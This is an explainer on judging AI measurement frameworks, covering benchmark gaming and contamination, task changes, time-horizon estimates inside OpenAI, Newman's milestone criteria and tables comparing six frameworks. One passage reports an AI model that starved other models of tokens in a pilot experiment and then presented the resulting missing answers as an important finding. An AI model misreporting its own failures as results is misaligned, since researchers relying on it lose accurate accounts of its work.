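When developers have little reason to raise a test score, test-specific skill $S$ is small and about the same for every model, so the score $M$ follows general ability $A$. Once the score affects sales, developers will work on whichever part is easier to raise. If a month's work adds either one point of general ability or three points of test-specific skill, the score can rise quickly with little change in ability. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a high-school student specifically for the SAT.

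It can also happen by accident. Contamination means that a test's questions or answers are in the model's training data, and since developers train on much of the public internet, a published test easily ends up there. OpenAI had this worry about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. It therefore built a new version from vulnerabilities that had appeared in the previous three months:

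| Model | ExploitBench | Version from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Contamination may not fully explain these large drops, because the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI could test this by having human experts attempt both sets. If the experts did equally well on each, contamination would be the likelier cause.

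Astra beat the older model on both sets, and by more points on the new one. It also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it can't have memorised. So ExploitBench ranked the two models correctly, but its scores were badly misleading about how often either would succeed on fresh material, which is what a software company needs to know.

### Does it stay comparable when its tasks change?

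OpenAI's launch page lists Astra at 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 58.7. At the end of the same month, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Astra at 53 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 41, probably because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index that September. Astra lost about 8 points and the Gemini model about 18, so nobody can convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a constant. Someone who compared a model's August score with a rival's October score would be comparing results from different tests.

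Scores from old and new task sets can be made comparable by running old models on the new tasks or keeping some old tasks in the new set. Epoch AI's capability index does something similar automatically, since models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two. Past scores can still shift slightly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 when Lee compared it with Astra and 166 by late October, presumably because more benchmark results had come in.

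Removing easy tasks lowers scores, as happened when Artificial Analysis took solved physics problems out of its index. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its office trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step, but the trial's average doesn't count it.

### Does it predict results outside the test?

Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how well a model will do at tasks outside the benchmark. Epoch AI checked this with tasks from its own work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and judged the results by the standard it uses for employees.

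A score doesn't convey what went wrong in some of the failures. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra gave the models too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch's house style, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

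Hong found in November that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer models that led Epoch AI's capability index, still fell short of the employee standard. The index was a fair guide to which models would do well, but it could not be used to tell whether the best would be good enough for Epoch, because no point on its scale marks that standard.

A trial of 11 tasks at one research group can't represent all office work, but the failure is consistent with what happened with freelance projects in 2025. Clients for such projects don't pay 65% of the fee for 65% of the job. The data company Scale AI reviewed hundreds of rejected submissions from AI agents and found that 45.6% were not of professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as cut-off videos and empty folders.

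### Task length inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that build AI can also check benchmarks against the work they give their own systems. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to read its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long a person would have needed, and judge whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours needed someone to intervene at least once.

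A November follow-up counted only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates, which are in the top two rows here. The bottom two rows are a rough calculation from them:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
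| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

To get the horizons, place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are one doubling apart, and draw METR's curve through them. For October, the slope per doubling is

$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.46$$

and the horizons follow from it. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80% figures extend it far below two hours.

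Technology writer Ramez Naam thinks data like these discredit the famous charts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR time horizons and compares these with the internal figures that OpenAI and Google report. For the best model of 1 September, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is widening.

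His 12 minutes is close to the 16 in the table, so the level is probably about right. But the comparison is open to several objections, some of which he lists himself.

The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting one scale into another, not from a measurement. METR had said in May that its own measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the conversion is wrong at that length, the error may not come from METR's chart.

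It also describes the best model from any company, while OpenAI and Google were reporting on their own models, so some of the gap may come from Anthropic being far ahead. When Naam matches each company's figure to that company's own model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. This removes about three-quarters of the gap, but the remainder is still very large.

METR's tasks generally have a solution, but a researcher may ask for something that can't be done because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, this alone cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, but cuts the 50% horizon by only about a third. A 33-fold gap would shrink to about 7-fold.

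METR's and OpenAI's task hours may not be comparable either, because METR mostly times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI uses a classifier to estimate the time. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise in success could come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also depends heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

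Even after all these allowances, METR's hours are not the length of task that people can hand to an AI without checking the work. Whether the growth in those hours carries over is less clear than Naam suggests. On the rough calculation above, the 80% horizon hardly moved in seven months, which supports him. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a rate of about one doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's recent estimate of 3.6 months, but it is the same kind of trend. The agents got much better at tasks they used to fail, but only slightly more dependable on short ones.

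### Purposes, and people who don't share them

A framework should state its purpose, because the purpose determines which figures are relevant. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. This figure is an excellent measure of how heavily researchers use AI, but it is weak evidence of whether research is going faster, since an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful.

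Companies with the same broad purpose can still produce figures that can't be compared. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision. Some of the ratings came from Claude itself. OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show which company is doing better.

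Some frameworks state their purpose clearly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, proposes the time horizon to express what AI can do in terms of what people can do. The GDPx benchmark is meant to track the best models in the fields where they are worth the most money. For that reason, Kan and colleagues did not choose its fields by their share of the economy, the method other tests use, and they deliberately left out government and real estate.

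A clear purpose can make a framework useless to people with other goals, so a separate criterion is whether people who disagree about the goal can all use it. For example, an overall GDPx score doesn't help the head of a housing department. Others might prefer to test the duties that workers most want to give up.

A measurement framework is more useful when it publishes the score for each field. Suppose one model scores 80 in law and 40 in software, and a rival scores 60 in both. A law firm would prefer the first model and a software company the second, but neither could tell which to choose from the averages, which are both 60. Readers can reweight the published scores to suit their needs, but they can't account for a field that nobody tested.

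### Newman's tests for a milestone

Some people prefer to track milestones, such as the first time an AI writes a good novel, instead of scores. Steve Newman has proposed four criteria for a good milestone. It should be clear, it should be easy to judge, and it should matter to the economy, society or the development of AI. It should also directly reflect what people want to know about, rather than a proxy for it. The bar exam, for example, is a proxy for practising law, and GPT-4 could pass it while lacking skills a lawyer needs, such as a reliable memory.

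The eight questions cover his fourth test least well. It says that a milestone shouldn't allow "degenerate solutions", which satisfy its wording but not its purpose. For example, a program called Racter met the impressive-sounding milestone "An AI publishes a work of fiction" in 1984, with a book that people bought because a computer had written it. Requiring several successes, judged by the same standards as human work, rules out most such flukes.

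Counting milestones can also mislead. Newman imagines a robot athlete that reaches champion level at skiing, then tennis, gymnastics and swimming. It seems close to mastering every Olympic sport, until someone notices that it has never played a team sport or one with physical contact. The count rose steadily because the robot had not yet attempted the sports that required new abilities.

He prefers real work, such as resolving a given share of the open requests on public software projects. But he points out that once AI can handle a certain kind of request, people will use it to clear them, leaving only the requests that AI can't do. The success rate could then stay flat while AI improves.

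### Where the criteria conflict

Newman considers freezing today's list of software requests. That would keep scores comparable over time, but people will go on resolving those requests, and their solutions will end up in training data. A fixed measure therefore becomes easier to contaminate, and eventually scores get too close to the maximum to show further improvement. Replacing the tasks solves both problems, but the new scores can't be compared with past ones.

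The usual compromise is to run the old and new versions of a benchmark side by side for a while. Linking their scores requires models that score somewhere in the middle on both. If testers wait until every current model gets nearly everything right on the old version, they can no longer tell from its scores how far apart those models are. For FrontierMath Tier 4, testers had about a year to run both versions.

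Secrecy causes a similar conflict. Private questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check whether they measure what they are supposed to. An independent auditor can help, but outsiders then have to trust the auditor.

Realistic tests tend to be less precise because experts have to mark work such as research plans by hand, which limits the number of tasks. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, the standard error of its score is about 15 percentage points with 11 independent tasks and 3 points with 228, the number in METR's January suite. Epoch AI's office trial is closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks are, but it is much worse for distinguishing two similar models.

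The purpose of a measurement determines which criterion should take priority. A historian of AI can accept a test with little relation to useful work if it has stayed the same for ten years. A company deciding whether to let an AI work unsupervised needs new, realistic tasks and has little use for scores from 2020.

### Six frameworks compared

The verdicts below are as of late 2026. Three of the frameworks track AI progress without a stated endpoint: a dashboard of indicators (such as the AI Index), METR's time horizon, and Epoch AI's capability index.

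| Question | Dashboard | Time horizon | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures what it names? | Yes: papers are papers and dollars are dollars | Yes, if the name includes "software tasks" | No: "capability" is wider than the available benchmarks |
| Scale supports the claims? | Yes, if nobody adds the indicators together | Yes for growth in task length, no for growth in ability | Yes for rankings, no for "twice as fast" |
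| Room at the top? | Yes: it can always add harder tests | Yes for now, thanks to November's longer tasks | Yes: new benchmarks extend it |
| Holds up as a target? | No: developers train for the tests it reports | No: training favours work that a computer can check | No: it inherits its benchmarks' weaknesses |
| Comparable after changes? | No: each new test starts a new line | No: new tasks moved GPT-5 by 55% | Yes: shared models link old and new tests |
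| Predicts outside results? | No: spending and papers are weak guides to ability | No: horizons inside OpenAI look far shorter | No: its leaders fell short of Epoch's standard |
| Usable despite disagreement? | Yes: readers pick their own indicators | Yes, if both sides care about software | No: the supply of benchmarks sets the weights |
| States its purpose? | No: "tracking AI" excludes almost nothing | Yes: AI ability in human terms | Yes: comparing models that took different tests |

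The other three measure AI against people: the fractions that Hanson and AI Impacts collected from experts, Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, and Google DeepMind's cognitive profile. The profile has no results for real systems yet, so some judgments about it rest only on its design.

| Question | Expert fractions | AGI score | Cognitive profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures what it names? | No: answers may reflect years in the field | No: 90% is possible without long-term memory | Not yet: several abilities lack good tests |
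| Scale supports the claims? | No: a fraction needs equal steps | No: 57% isn't 57% of the way | Yes: percentiles need only order |
| Room at the top? | Yes, in fields far from human level | Yes overall, though mathematics is full | No: it stops at the best person in the sample |
| Holds up as a target? | Yes: there is no test to train on | Yes, if graders keep writing new questions | Yes by design: the tasks are private |
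| Comparable after changes? | No: fields and respondents both change | No: graders may choose different tests | Yes, if people take the new tasks too |
| Predicts outside results? | No: the rates given for language were far too slow | No: GPT-5 had 57% but finished 1.7% of freelance projects | Unknown: nobody has profiled a real system |
| Usable despite disagreement? | No: each expert imagines a different goal | Yes, with the ten scores in place of the total | Yes: there is no total to argue over |
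| States its purpose? | Yes: estimating when AI will reach human level | Yes: finding the gap to a well-educated adult | Yes: showing strengths and weaknesses against people |
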